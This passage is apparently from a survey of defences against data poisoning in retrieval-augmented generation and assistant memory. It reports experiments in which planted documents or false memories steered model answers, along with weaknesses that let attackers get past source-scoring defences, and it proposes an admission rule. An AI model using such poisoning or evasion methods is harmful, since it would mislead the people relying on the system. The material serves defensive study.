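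The closest published rule is Louck's, which requires two independent trusted parties to support a consequential action. In Louck's system, anything derived from an untrusted item stays untrusted, so a web page's contents don't become trusted when an agent summarises them in its own notes or a trusted tool repeats them.

Louck tested the system with eight leading models. Attacks that disguised an untrusted origin succeeded up to 68% of the time against other defences and never against Louck's. The guarantee assumes that every item gets the right origin label and that an attacker can't compromise two trusted parties. It doesn't cover ordinary answers, which can draw on untrusted memories as long as the system shows their source.

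### Ranking documents by source

Several recent systems use simpler information about sources. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a fixed reliability score for its source type. The scores were 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government sources, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated pages and 0.30 for AI-generated pages. A peer-reviewed document therefore scored about 2.4 times as high as an equally similar user-generated one.

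They tested this on 120 health documents, ten of them adversarial, with ten questions. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%, but the adversarial share fell only from 32% to 28% (from 16 of the 50 places to 14). The adversarial share fell on four questions, stayed the same on four and rose on two. They suggest that on those two, the new ranking pushed out honest documents that also had low reliability scores.

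The test favoured the method, because every adversarial document carried a label with a low score. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon report that documents with falsely elevated labels were harder to suppress. They treat all of these results as exploratory because the test had only ten questions. Even when the labels are correct, source types don't measure independence, since three peer-reviewed reports on the same clinical trial would each get 0.95.

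Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, instead update each source's score after users report whether an answer was correct. A public blockchain stores the scores so that no single party can secretly change them. The researchers simulated six sources, replacing between 0 and 100% of the correct answers in each with random text. With a small Llama model, accuracy rose from 30.6% to between 42.7% and 49.9%, depending on how they measured each document's contribution. When the sources held different documents, accuracy rose only from 28.7% to about 30%, partly because the most reliable source often had nothing relevant.

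The blockchain protects the scores but does not show that the sources have different owners. An owner registers with a pair of cryptographic keys, which anyone can generate. Every source in the experiments started with the same score, so unless something limits registration, an owner with a bad score could register again to reset it. Lu and colleagues did not test repeat registration or one owner with several sources.

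An operator can also avoid scores by admitting only documents on an approved list. A master's thesis, He (2026), *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, tested such a list on UK building guidance. With no defence, five planted passages per question produced the attacker's answer on 33 of 150 questions. Filtering by the list had no measurable effect on accuracy when nothing was planted. But the filter didn't check content, so it blocked a genuine new amendment, just as it would a planted document, until someone added the amendment to the list.

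When the thesis left a real amendment off the list, the amendment's wording still reached the model on 14 of 16 measurable questions. The system had built a knowledge graph from its documents without recording which documents the graph's descriptions came from. Planted text also reached the model through these descriptions. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) noted that scoring sources requires provenance for each chunk of text. The amendment experiment suggests that summaries and graph entries made from those chunks need provenance too.

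### When distrust removes the truth

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, measured the harm from distrusting a source in an assistant's memory. For each of 120 questions, the experiment added to the memory three short conversations that stated the same false answer. These made up 1.2% of the memory and reduced accuracy from 85% to 30%. A filter that screened new memories for malicious content rejected none of them, because they contained no instructions and their only fault was that they were false.

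The system, which Karunanidhi's company develops, also ranks memories by adding points for similarity to the question and for the trust level of the channel they came through. With the default weights, a trusted memory could outrank an untrusted one only if the untrusted one's lead in similarity was below 0.175. The planted memories led by 0.32, so the trust points made no significant difference. Karunanidhi then raised the weight on trust, which increased the limit to 0.544.

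| What came through untrusted channels | Accuracy without trust weighting | Accuracy with the higher weight |
|---|---|---|
| Only the planted memories | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| Planted memories and harmless irrelevant ones | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| The true evidence, with nothing planted | 85.8% | 4.2% |

In the last row, the higher weight kept all the true evidence out of the results, and the assistant nearly always declined to answer. The 70% in the middle row is inflated because the weight also removed irrelevant memories that would have distracted the model.

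Karunanidhi argues that no weight of this kind can work, since one large enough to stop the attack would also exclude honest evidence from untrusted channels. The experiment covered only two weights, so this argument rests on the scoring formula. Karunanidhi instead proposes limiting how many of the retrieved memories can come from untrusted channels, but has not built or tested this. The limit would leave some room for honest evidence from those channels, though planted memories could fill that room too.

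### An admission rule for one entry

An operator could combine grouping, vote caps and separate access in a rule for storing knowledge entries:

1. Record who published each supporting document and where its author learned the fact.
2. Group documents that share a publisher or owner, or whose claims lead back to the same origin. If a document belongs to two groups, merge them.
3. Give each group one vote, however many documents it contains.
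4. Confirm, outside the documents, which groups had their own access to the fact.
5. Accept the entry if at least two of the votes come from groups with separate access. Otherwise, hold it as unconfirmed and don't let it support other entries.

If a group with access contradicts the entry, a person should examine the conflict. Groups without access can't settle it, because an attacker can create as many of them as needed.

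Suppose a museum opened in 1987, and six documents support the opening date given in its entry. A check that only counts documents would accept every entry in this table.

| The six supporting documents | Votes | Votes with separate access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted pages at six addresses, giving 1992 | 1 to 6 | 0 | Unconfirmed |
| Six newspapers carrying one agency report of the 1987 opening | 1 | 1 | Unconfirmed |
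| Six pages from the museum, the only honest source, giving 1987 | 1 | 1 | Unconfirmed |
| Four museum pages and two from the council's own inspection, giving 1987 | 2 | 2 | Accepted |

The planted pages fail even if the operator doesn't notice that one party wrote them. They might get six votes, but none of their authors had access to the fact. This is the main advantage over copy detection, which has to recognise copies before it can discount them.

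The six newspapers count as one vote because only the agency's reporter attended the opening. If one paper had also sent its own reporter, the entry would have two votes from sources with separate access, which would satisfy the rule. An operator who took each paper's byline as proof of access would wrongly count six votes.

An attacker could try to block a true claim by making honest sources look connected. For example, a backdated page might appear to be the origin of both the museum's account and the council's. The operator should therefore merge groups based on what the documents themselves cite or when the system collected them, never because a third party claims to be their source.

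### The cost to a lone honest source

The rule withholds the museum's own date even though it is correct. Suppose a system receives 100 such entries, each from a single source that has direct access and is right 95% of the time. The rule would keep out about five false entries and about 95 true ones. If a second, independent source of equal accuracy agreed, the odds that a yes/no claim is true would rise from 19 to 1 to 361 to 1, but no such source exists for many facts. On a corpus like the original Natural Questions one, where most queries retrieved only one correct passage, the rule would probably withhold many facts unless a wider search found more evidence.

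The loss is smaller if unconfirmed entries remain available and are labeled as unconfirmed. The assistant could answer that the museum gives 1987 as its opening date and that no second source has confirmed it. That is probably enough for a casual question, but the operator could require confirmation first for a payment or a medical dose.

The label should also state whether the entry has any source with confirmed access. Otherwise the museum's 1987 and the attacker's 1992 would both be labeled "unconfirmed", and a model that gives more weight to repeated claims might choose the date supported by six pages.
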